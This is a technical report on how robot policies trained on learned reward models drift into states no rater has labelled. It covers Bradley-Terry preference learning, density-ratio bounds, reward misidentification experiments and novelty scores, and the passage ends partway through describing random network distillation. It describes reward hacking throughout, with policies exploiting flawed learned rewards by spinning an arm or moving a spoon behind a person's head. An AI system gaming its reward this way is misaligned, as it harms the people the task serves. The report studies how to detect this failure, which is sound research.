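# Detecting coverage gaps when robot policies drift into states no rater has labelled

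## How robots learn rewards from human labels, and what a coverage gap is

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, a reward function scores what it did, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. Video games already have a score, but for tasks such as wiping a table or feeding a person, somebody has to write the reward as a function of camera images and joint angles, which is hard to do well. A common alternative is to have people judge recordings of the robot, and then to train a reward model (a function that scores robot behaviour) on their judgements.

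People can only judge behaviour the robot has already produced, and training then changes that behaviour. An improved robot may spend much of its time in situations nobody has judged, where the reward model's scores are extrapolations.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that much later work follows. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) lays out a close variant as four phases that repeat:

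1. The current policy, at first a random one, acts in the environment, and the system records its rollouts. A rollout is one recorded execution of a policy.
2. Raters, the people who judge the behaviour, look at pairs of clips from those rollouts and choose the better clip in each pair.
3. A training algorithm fits the reward model to all the judgements so far.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy against the reward model's scores, and the new policy produces the next rollouts.

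Learning a reward from human comparisons takes little of the raters' time. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and raters needed an average of three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 such comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. The team also asked for comparisons less often as training went on, cutting the rate by about half each time the number of elapsed time steps doubled.

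On real robots, this loop runs more slowly. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to lift and stack objects, ran the new policy, sent some of its rollouts back to the raters and refitted the reward model. They typically repeated this cycle two or three times per task. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe both training the policy once on a fixed set of judged rollouts and alternating between new rollouts, new labels and new training. The label sets can be tiny. *CLIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes policies for a humanoid robot, bases its reward model on a total of 100 human comparisons between roughly 200 rollouts across all tasks.

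Engineers do not have to go back to the raters for more labels. Labelling takes human time, so it is tempting to stop collecting labels once the reward model looks good and keep training the policy.

In this invented example, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. The task is patterned on a simulated feeding task in Tien, He and colleagues' *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), but the numbers are made up. Raters have compared 400 of the robot's rollouts in pairs. The spoon comes from the front in 392 of them and from the side or behind the head in the other 8.

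### What raters supply

Besides making comparisons, a rater can pass or fail a whole rollout, grade its ending from 1 to 5, or mark how far the task has progressed at each moment. Cabi and colleagues had raters mark progress by drawing a curve between 0 and 1 while scrubbing through the video, with the top band reserved for moments when the robot had reached the goal. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Raters agreed well about which moments of an episode were better but often scaled their curves differently, so the team ignored the exact heights and trained the reward model on the order of moments within each episode and on the success threshold.

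A single comparison can involve several judgements. If one rollout is faster and the other safer, "which is better?" has no obvious answer, so Torne and colleagues let raters name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 evaluators built on large pretrained models and caution that scores of the same form may mean different things. A number may represent progress through the task, a preference or an expected future return.

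Pass marks and grades have a fixed zero point, which comparisons lack. Each mark or grade still applies to only one rollout, so the reward model has to extrapolate to rollouts that nobody marked.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into a reward, most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be two clips, and let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The total score of a clip is $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$. The model assumes that a rater picks the first clip with probability

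$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)]\big)}.$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

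The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding a constant $c$ to the score of every step raises both totals by $kc$ when each clip has $k$ steps, so the probabilities stay the same and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine $c$. If the lengths differ, a term $(k_1-k_2)c$ remains and the labels do constrain $c$. The undetermined constant is harmless when every rollout has the same length. It matters when a rollout can end early, because a large positive $c$ rewards prolonging the rollout and a large negative one rewards ending it by any means. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and a constant spread. They also removed variable-length episodes, but for a different reason, which was that the timing of an episode's end leaked information about the task.

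The scale of the reward is also fixed, but only by an assumption about how raters make mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show what remains undetermined about a reward even with unlimited data. If raters never erred, doubling every reward would leave every comparison unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model can fix the scale because it uses the rate of mistakes to infer how close two clips are in reward, so the scale is only as reliable as that model of human error (probably not very). When raters compare only complete rollouts from the starting position, the comparisons also can't detect a bonus that is added when the robot enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. This bonus doesn't change the best policy.

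The last ambiguity in their analysis concerns transitions that the robot cannot reach from its starting states. Even unlimited comparisons don't constrain the reward for these transitions, but this is harmless because the robot never makes them. Problems arise when the set of labels is finite and the robot can reach a state that no rater has judged.

### Where the labels lie and where the policy goes

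The visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$, written $d^\pi(s,a)$, is the share of its time steps that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. "State" here means whatever the reward model receives as input about the robot and its surroundings. Policy drift is the change in $d^\pi$ as training proceeds. The labelled states are the states contained in the behaviour that raters judged, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of labelled time steps at a given state and action. The density ratio is

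$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

or in words, how much more often the current policy visits a state than the labelled data do. A value of 1 means equally often. Where the policy goes and no label exists, the ratio is infinite. (With continuous states, densities take the place of shares.)

For the feeding robot, whole rollouts can serve as a coarse stand-in for time steps. Approaches from the side or behind make up 8 of 400 labelled rollouts, or 2%. If they make up 30 of 100 new rollouts after further training (another invented figure), their density ratio is 0.30/0.02 = 15, while the ratio for frontal approaches is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7.

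Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, often summarise coverage by the largest ratio of the policy's density to the dataset's over all states and actions. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives the usual interpretation that a large value means the dataset misses state-action pairs the policy visits, which makes it difficult to learn about that policy from the data.

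Labels can also accumulate in states the policy does not visit. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that, in a small navigation task, two widely used methods of choosing clips for raters often chose ones outside the current policy's visitation distribution. A growing number of labels is therefore weak evidence that they cover the states the policy now visits.

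### Why a comparison covers a difference

A comparison label constrains only the difference between two clips' total scores, so a state can appear in a judged clip and still not be covered. Suppose two frontal feeding rollouts share the same first three seconds and differ only in the final second. The score of the shared part appears in both totals and cancels, so the label gives information only about the final second. Or suppose every rollout with an early tilt of the spoon also slows down near the lips. The comparisons then constrain the combined value of tilting and slowing, but not how to divide it between them. A later policy that tilts without slowing gets a score that no rater has checked, although each of its states looks familiar on its own.

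*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be by constructing problems in which the density ratio never exceeds $C$ at any single step but reaches $C^H$ over a whole trajectory of $H$ steps. With a ratio of 2 and ten steps, that is 1,024. The paper also proves that a bound on the per-step ratio cannot guarantee a good policy when raters compare whole trajectories. In the worst case, the policy's shortfall stays above a fixed level however many comparisons the learner has, even if the true reward is a simple sum over steps. These problems were built for a proof, and the effect is probably milder in a real kitchen. Short clips should also help, because each label covers fewer steps, though Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips.

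Zhan and colleagues note that comparisons can bound the error in the reward difference between two trajectories but not in the reward of one alone, so their algorithm measures every policy against a reference distribution of behaviour. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline for the same reason. If raters had compared the feeding robot's 8 unusual rollouts only with one another, the labels would rank those 8 but would not directly show whether any of them is better than a frontal approach. A useful label for a new region compares behaviour there with behaviour the raters have already ranked.

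### Coverage gap and reward-model error

A coverage gap is a region that the policy visits and where the existing labels do not determine the reward, but new labels from that region would. The second of these conditions can be defined exactly, using the set of all reward functions of the chosen kind that fit the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. Zhan and colleagues build this set by keeping each function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. If functions in the set differ on how behaviour in the region compares with behaviour elsewhere, the labels do not determine the reward there. The reward model's score for the region then depends on incidental details of its design and training.

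This happens easily in the feeding task, where two reward functions rank rollouts with frontal approaches in nearly the same way. One penalises the distance between spoon and mouth. The other uses the signed front-to-back difference, so its score keeps rising as the spoon travels past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues found that reward models often learn the second function. Only 8 labelled rollouts in 400 could be used to tell the two apart.

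A high density ratio therefore suggests a coverage gap but doesn't prove one. If the reward model could use only the absolute distance from spoon to mouth, and raters cared about nothing else, labels on frontal approaches would be enough to learn the reward for approaches from the side, even at a ratio of 15. Zhan and colleagues account for this by using a coverage measure that depends on the class of reward functions as well as on the data. This measure is at most the square root of the trajectory-level density ratio, and can be much smaller when the class is restricted.

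This report uses "reward-model error" narrowly, to mean a wrong score that persists where labels are plentiful, because of the model, its inputs or its training. Suppose the feeding robot's only camera cannot see the lips when the spoon comes from the side. A spoon at the lips and a spoon at the cheek then produce the same image, so the reward model would give both the same score even with a thousand more labels. The guarantee that Zhan and colleagues prove excludes such cases by assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward.

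Researchers can distinguish a coverage gap from reward-model error by having raters label some rollouts from the suspect region, retraining the reward model on part of those labels, and measuring its error on the rest. The error falls if the problem was a coverage gap, but stays roughly the same if it was reward-model error. If the region has both problems, the error falls only partway.

A bad policy can have other causes, and each of them can pass for a coverage gap:

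- Rater ambiguity: the question has no stable answer, so different raters, or one rater on different days, label the same pair in opposite ways.
- Overfitting: the reward model has memorised quirks of its training comparisons and predicts held-out comparisons from the same kind of rollout badly.
- Failure of the policy training itself: the algorithm never finds the behaviour that the reward model scores highly, which Tien and colleagues rule out by checking that the learned reward ranks the resulting policy above one trained on the true reward.
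- Exploitation of the reward: policy training searches for high scores and so tends to find the places where the reward model errs upwards, whether a missing label or a flawed model put the error there.

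## Why learned rewards fail in states the policy reaches later

Let $x$ be the position of the feeding robot's spoon on a front-to-back line through the person's mouth. The mouth is at 0, with positive values in front of the face and negative values behind the head. Suppose the true reward at each step is $-|x|$, the negative of the distance to the mouth, so the highest possible reward is 0. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example. Leaving aside the 8 unusual rollouts for now, the spoon starts at 1.0 in the other 392 and never comes closer than 0.1, because the early policy wasn't good enough to reach the mouth.

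A reward model that has learned the signed difference, $-x$, matches the true reward on all 392 rollouts, so it ranks every labelled pair correctly. But at $x=-0.5$ the model gives +0.5, while the true reward is -0.5. More frontal comparisons could not reveal this error.

The model's output gives no sign that this score is doubtful. For example, suppose the spoon stays at -0.5, behind the head, throughout one ten-step clip and at 0.1 throughout another. The learned rewards total +5 and -1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula that difference of 6 gives a 99.8% chance that a rater prefers the first clip. The true rewards total -5 and -1, which gives a chance of about 2%.

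The 8 unusual rollouts provide only slight evidence against $-x$. If raters compare pairs drawn at random from all 400 rollouts, about 4% of the pairs include at least one of the 8. A reward model that got only those pairs wrong would still predict 96% of the comparisons correctly. Most engineers would be satisfied with that accuracy and would probably attribute the errors to rater mistakes.

The signed distance is a systematic mistake because it continues a pattern that holds in the labelled data. Scores on unfamiliar states can also be close to arbitrary. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) separates these two failures for rewards learned from demonstrations. A robot that watched people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when people were trying to keep liquids away from electronics. A reward learned from packing a paintbrush may give modelling clay an arbitrary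 value.

### Optimisation selects overestimates

When the learned reward is too high in a state that no rater has judged, the policy moves toward that state and stays there, whereas a reward that is too low only makes the policy avoid the state and, at worst, miss an opportunity.

A few lines of algebra make this exact. Let $J(\pi)$ be the mean true reward per step under policy $\pi$, let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the mean learned reward, and let $E(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$ be the mean overestimate. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest learned reward and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true reward. By definition $\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge \hat J(\pi^*)$. Writing each side as true reward plus overestimate and rearranging gives

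$$E(\hat\pi)-E(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;0.$$

The middle term is the regret, the true reward lost by optimising the learned score instead of the true one. The learned score therefore overestimates the policy that maximises it by at least this much more than it overestimates the truly best policy. If the feeding robot's arm can reach back to -0.5, the policy that maximises $-x$ holds the spoon there, with an overestimate of 1.0 and a regret of 0.5. The truly best policy holds the spoon at 0, where the learned score is correct.

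This can happen even when the errors aren't systematic. Suppose a robot chooses among 256 equally good plans, and the reward model's errors on them are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The highest-scoring plan's score will be about 2.8 standard deviations too high on average. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

A policy that climbs a flawed learned reward can still make real progress at first. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) analyses a robot that plans by sampling many candidate plans and shifting weight towards those with high learned scores. Bakshi and Bose prove that the true return of a plan drawn from those weights rises exactly as long as true and learned returns are positively correlated under the current weights. For the feeding robot, the correlation is perfect in front of the face, so a policy that climbs the learned score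 brings the spoon closer to the mouth. Past the mouth, the correlation turns negative. The learned score climbs at the same rate on both sides of the mouth, so an engineer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

### How far a small error can grow

Write the reward model's error at a state and action as $e(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)$. Engineers can estimate its average size on labelled states, at least in simulations where the true reward is known. The average that matters for the policy is the one over the states it visits, and the density ratio $w=d^\pi/\mu$ connects the two:

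$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|\;\le\;w_{\max}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|.$$

The equality comes from multiplying and dividing by $\mu$, and the inequality comes from replacing every density ratio with the largest one. The mean error under the policy is therefore at most the largest ratio times the mean error on labelled states. With a labelled error of 0.02 and a largest ratio of 50, the bound is 1.0. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, the error cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no new information about it.

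The feeding robot can reach this bound. Suppose its reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right on frontal approaches but overrates approaches from the side or behind by 1.0. These approaches make up 2% of the labelled data, so the mean labelled error is 0.02. After further training they make up 30% of new rollouts, a density ratio of 15, and the mean error is 0.30, which is 15 times 0.02. If the policy ends up approaching only from the side or behind, the ratio is 50 and the mean error is 1.0.

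Outside the labelled states, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. With the 8 unusual rollouts removed, the model $-x$ has zero error on the labelled data but an error of 1.0 at $x=-0.5$.

The largest ratio is a crude summary because one rarely visited state can determine it. Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that uses an average instead. The apparent gain from optimisation differs from the true gain by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error under a reference distribution and $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the same distribution. They use the planner's own candidate plans as the reference, but the algebra also works with the labelled data. For the feeding robot at 30%, $\chi^2$ is about 4.0 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.14, so the bound is 0.28. The mean error also rises by 0.28, from 0.02 to 0.30. This bound suits rewards learned from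 comparisons because adding a constant to every score changes neither side. The error in the simpler bound is meaningful only once that constant is fixed.

Both bounds concern the error in the score, but what the person being fed cares about is regret. Combining the density-ratio bound with the selection inequality gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big(w_{\max}^{\hat\pi}+w_{\max}^{\pi^*}\big)\,\varepsilon,$$

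where $\varepsilon$ is the mean error on labelled states. If the labelled data give some weight to everything the robot can reach, the ratios are finite and the regret goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. This is a real guarantee, but the order of the conditions matters. Fix the error threshold first, at 2% say, and some set of labelled data will always meet it and still allow nearly the worst possible regret. Let 98% of the labelled data lie in states with a true reward of 0.99, scored correctly, and let 2% lie in states with a true reward of 0 that the model scores at 1. If the robot can get to the bad states and stay there, the best policy under the learned reward does so, and loses 0.99 per step. A low error figure therefore guarantees little unless it comes with an account of where the labelled states lie.

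### Early signs in frozen reward models

The first evidence came from experiments in which Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. One variant, which used only comparisons gathered at the start of training, did poorly. They attributed this to the distribution of visited states, which kept moving, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

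A follow-up on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), had a similar result. It found persistent reward hacking, where the agent collects a high learned reward without playing as intended, only when the preference feedback was frozen. It also found that random exploration at the start of training yields clips so similar that a rater can't convey much by comparing them. Starting from expert demonstrations helped greatly in games that are hard to explore, and a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

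Neither paper set out to explain why a reward model with good predictions would produce bad behaviour.

### The first systematic test

Tien and colleagues set out to explain this failure and tested the reward model under favourable conditions. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; in Feeding, an arm brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, an arm scratches a spot on a person's arm. The labels came from each task's known true reward, so rater error could not explain a failure. To produce rollouts of varying quality, the team took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. Comparing every pair among 324 such rollouts gave 52,326 preferences. They added input features so that the reward model could observe everything the true reward depended on, and held back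 a test set of 1,770 comparisons among 60 separate rollouts.

They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps of reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned score of the first policy | Learned score of the second policy |
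|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Tien and colleagues call this pattern reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. High test accuracy rules out ordinary overfitting. The last two columns show that in all three tasks the learned reward scores the failed policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm did optimise the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself.

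The same check can also show that the reward model is not at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time with the full set of comparisons. But the learned reward gave that policy a score of 191 and the policy trained on the true reward a score of 816, so the reward model was broadly right and the problem lay in policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the reward model's better result here to the true reward depending essentially on one feature, forward speed, which the model received directly as an input.

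In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast because the reward model had learned a small positive weight on rotation speed. States with high rotation speed had slightly higher true rewards in the labelled data. A small weight does little harm at the speeds in the training data, but a policy that spins the arm many times faster also gets a much larger bonus. In Feeding, the reward model had learned the signed difference, so the spoon moved towards the back of the head. In Itch Scratching, the reward model had also learned the signed difference, along with a spurious weight on two of the robot's joints that led it to circle the last section of its arm.

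The 52,326 preferences come from only 324 rollouts. Extra comparisons among the same rollouts add information about how those rollouts rank, but they add no new states.

### What the drift measurements and variations found

Tien and colleagues measured policy drift by training a classifier to distinguish the states and actions used in reward learning from those visited during reinforcement learning. They used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ that is zero when they are the same. They then varied the conditions to see what made the learned rewards worse.

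**Distractor features** are inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles in Reacher. Reacher performance fell almost linearly as the team left more of them in. Removing them from Itch Scratching cut the measured divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because the error there was in how the reward model used the spoon's offset from the mouth, which the true reward depends on.

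To add label noise, the team simulated raters who chose between rollouts with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, which flipped just under 3% of the labels. Other simulated raters gave less weight to early steps, skipped pairs of poor rollouts, or flipped one answer in ten. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse, and a reward model with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than one with 0.985.

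For Feeding, they also measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one with EPIC, a metric that compares two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the reward-learning states, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states visited during reinforcement learning, the order reversed (0.164 against 0.130), so an engineer who checked only the labelled states would have picked the wrong model.

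**Hidden features.** When the reward model could not observe the food, success in Feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy that was equally blind to the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing input mattered for the reward and hardly at all for the control. (The fully informed reward model in this comparison did far better than the 60% in the main experiment, so these success rates depend a good deal on the set-up.)

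Hiding the food also raised the measured divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. This is a reward-model error, but it came with far more drift than the signed-distance mistake did, so large drift is a poor guide to which fault is present. Divergence is also an imperfect sign that there is a fault at all. Label noise raised it in three of the four set-ups the team measured, but lowered it slightly in Reacher with the largest dataset.

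### What more data and fresh labels changed

Adding labelled rollouts helped some tasks more than others. Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with all pairs from 40, 120 and 324 rollouts. In Feeding, success rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, which is consistent with additional rollouts filling in missing states. In Itch Scratching, success never rose above about 1%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from -13 to -43.

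The labelled rollouts already ranged from expert to fully random behaviour, but this variety in skill did not solve the problem. Taking rollouts from successive stages of a policy's training, another common way to get variety, did no better in Reacher. Correcting the signed-distance mistake requires enough rollouts where the spoon is behind the head and the label is bad. Rollouts of mixed quality contain few of these when nearly all of them start in front of the face.

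To keep the policy near the labelled states, Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the learned reward when their classifier could distinguish the policy's behaviour from the labelled data. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. Because they had trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it, the policy could exploit it as well as the learned reward, and performance became worse.

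Most surprisingly, the policy was still poor after 50 rounds of fresh labelling, even though test error was very low. Tien and colleagues started from a reward model trained on the original comparisons. In each round, they took 10 rollouts from the latest policy, labelled all the pairs among them and all the pairs between them and the older rollouts, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The result contrasts with the earlier Atari and robotics results, where continuing feedback prevented the problem. Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary, and it does not isolate a cause. One possibility is that further training changes a network that has already learned the wrong reward less than starting again would. Another is that even when the reward model fits the new rollouts well, the next states the policy reaches are still unlabelled.

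Bakshi and Bose got better results with fresh labels. They compared two sets of 500 labels on a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. One set covered only previously collected behaviour, while the other replaced half of those labels with labels on the planner's own behaviour. Under aggressive optimisation, the drawer opened in 11 of 20 runs with the first set and in 8 of 10 with the second, and the average return rose from 504 to 834. These are small numbers of runs.

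Even when continuing feedback successfully trains a policy, the resulting reward model may suit only that policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* tests this by training new policies from scratch on finished reward models, and finds that some learned rewards fail to train them well. How badly they fail can depend on the reward model's design and on the mix of rollouts in its training data. One plausible explanation is that a new policy passes through different states, including some that the old policy never visited or that few of the labels covered.

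### What later experiments confirm and correct

Bakshi and Bose ran the closest later test of the same failure, without reinforcement learning. Their planner samples 256 candidate plans around a policy that imitates the labelled behaviour, scores each with the reward model, and carries out the first action of a weighted average of the plans. A temperature controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The planner predicts each plan's outcome with the true simulator, so errors in predicting the physics can't explain a bad result.

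On the drawer task, the imitating policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. One of the researchers then labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true returns. The resulting reward model predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, the most of any they trained. Gentle optimisation against this model opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs, but hard optimisation opened it in none. Planning with the true reward at the same hard setting opened it every time. A small network that scored camera images, trained on 500 synthetic labels, had 87% held-out accuracy, and hard optimisation against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

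This supports the main finding of Tien and colleagues about held-out accuracy, and a measurement by Bakshi and Bose helps to explain it. They checked how well each reward model ranked the planner's own candidates, where the optimisation was taking place, and found that accuracy on labelled behaviour did not predict accuracy there. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores were almost uncorrelated with true returns among the candidates (0.07). A model for a simulated hopping robot showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation with the true reward per step of only 0.08 on labelled data but 0.66 among the candidates.

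Their results also show that a learned reward can remain useful outside the labelled states. On a window-opening task, most of the states lay outside the labelled data even without any search, yet harder optimisation still improved the true return at every label budget because the learned reward happened to extrapolate well there. Whether drift causes failure depends on how the reward model extrapolates and how strong the optimisation is.

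Checking state coverage alone would not reveal why the human-labelled drawer model failed. The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard optimisation opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did so again in 6 of 10 after they dropped 55 random pairs. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had been able to decide, still ordered by true return, the drawer never opened. The close pairs held information the planner needed, because a planner often has to choose among plans that differ only slightly. Two of the paper's authors provided all the human labels, so this explanation should be tested on a larger scale.

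Six small gridworld tasks in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) show how labels can fail to determine the reward. In each task, an irrelevant feature accompanies success. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. When the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm at the goal, although stopping anywhere would calm it. With standard preference learning, some random seeds produced a reward for reaching the goal and others a reward for the irrelevant feature, so labels collected under the same budget did not determine which reward was right. Each method's average return depended largely on how often it learned to reward the irrelevant feature. In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the standard method's average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8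 over five seeds.

Raters can help resolve this by labelling behaviour from the unfamiliar region or by giving more information with each label. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, asked for a short reason with each comparison. If a rater always sees a large red box beside a small blue one and prefers the red, a reason such as "because it picks up the large box" shows that size matters rather than colour. Their method encodes the reason as a direction in the reward model's internal representation and trains the model to explain the preference along that direction. In simulated manipulation, all the methods they compared predicted preferences well while size and colour kept their usual pairing, but accuracy diverged when the researchers swapped the colours. Reasons raised accuracy under such shifts by a factor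 of up to 1.5. The researchers created that shift by changing the objects, so it is still unclear whether reasons help as much when a policy's own training leads it to states where the reward model is wrong.

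## Measuring how far new rollouts lie from the labelled states

Counting visits cannot give a density ratio when each state is a camera image, because the robot never records exactly the same image twice. Engineers instead compute a novelty score, which measures how much a new state or rollout differs from the labelled states. They turn images and joint readings into feature vectors, score new vectors against the labelled ones, and set a threshold using held-out labelled rollouts. They then check whether the policy's new rollouts exceed the threshold more often than chance would explain.

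The reference set should contain only behaviour that raters judged, because including every recording would make unjudged behaviour look familiar. It should also include bad rollouts. Most of the robot detectors described below learn their scores from successful rollouts because they are meant to catch failures, so they treat any spill as novel. A measure of label coverage should treat a spill as familiar if raters have already given low ratings to fifty similar ones.

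### Choosing the features

The easiest features to compute describe the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, gripper opening and hand position. Lighting doesn't affect them, but they leave out everything beyond the robot. A full spoon and an empty one give the same joint angles, so these features wouldn't show the spilled food that ruined one of Tien and colleagues' feeding experiments.

Activations from inside the reward model retain only the information it uses, which removes a lot of irrelevant novelty. They also lose anything the reward model has wrongly learned to ignore. If it ignores food in the scene, for example, a detector built on its activations will miss the food too, even though raters would care about it.

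Several robot detectors use the policy's features. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) reuse the policy's image encoder in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* because they expect unusual features to indicate failure better than unusual raw images. This complicates tracking drift during training, because the encoder may change with every update. Liang and colleagues point out that monitors of this kind need refitting for each policy. Freezing the encoder of one early policy avoids the problem, but its features may suit later behaviour less well.

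A general vision encoder, pretrained on a large collection of images and kept fixed, detects objects that the reward model ignores. Its output also changes with lighting, clothing and wallpaper, and may barely change when a spoon moves two centimetres from the lips to the chin.

A detector given several kinds of features may not use them all. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave their detectors both images and robot state, and found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on visual detail. Computing separate scores for robot state and images, and checking both, is probably safer.

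### Scores fitted to the labelled states alone

Let $z$ be the feature vector of a new state. The simplest score is its average distance to the $k$ nearest labelled vectors $z_{(1)},\dots,z_{(k)}$:

$$u_k(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z-z_{(i)}\rVert .$$

This example uses the feeding robot's spoon position $x$ as the only feature and again excludes the 8 unusual rollouts. The labelled positions are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, so neighbouring positions are 0.1 apart (all numbers in this example are invented). A spoon behind the head at $x=-0.5$ is 0.6 from the nearest labelled position, six times the usual spacing. A spoon at the mouth, $x=0$, is only 0.1 away and so counts as familiar, although no labelled frontal rollout reached that position. This is harmless here because the signed-distance reward is still correct at 0.

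If one of the 8 unusual rollouts passed through $-0.5$, that rollout alone would reduce the nearest distance to zero. A larger $k$ helps, provided that each rollout supplies at most one neighbour. Under this limit, with $k=10$, at least two neighbours must come from frontal rollouts 0.6 or more away, so the score at $-0.5$ is at least 0.12 even if all 8 unusual rollouts pass through that point. A faster variant groups the labelled vectors into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

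Plain distance treats every feature alike. Mahalanobis distance rescales by how much the labelled states vary and by how their features vary together:

$$u_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the labelled vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The ten labelled positions have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so $x=-0.5$ scores 3.7 and $x=0$ scores 1.9. The weakness is the single centre. If half the labelled approaches came from the left and half from the right, the empty space between them would score as the most familiar place of all.

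Random network distillation (RND) needs no distances. It uses two neural networks:

1. The first network, $g$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed output.
2. Training adjusts the second network, $f_\theta$, to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on the labelled states.
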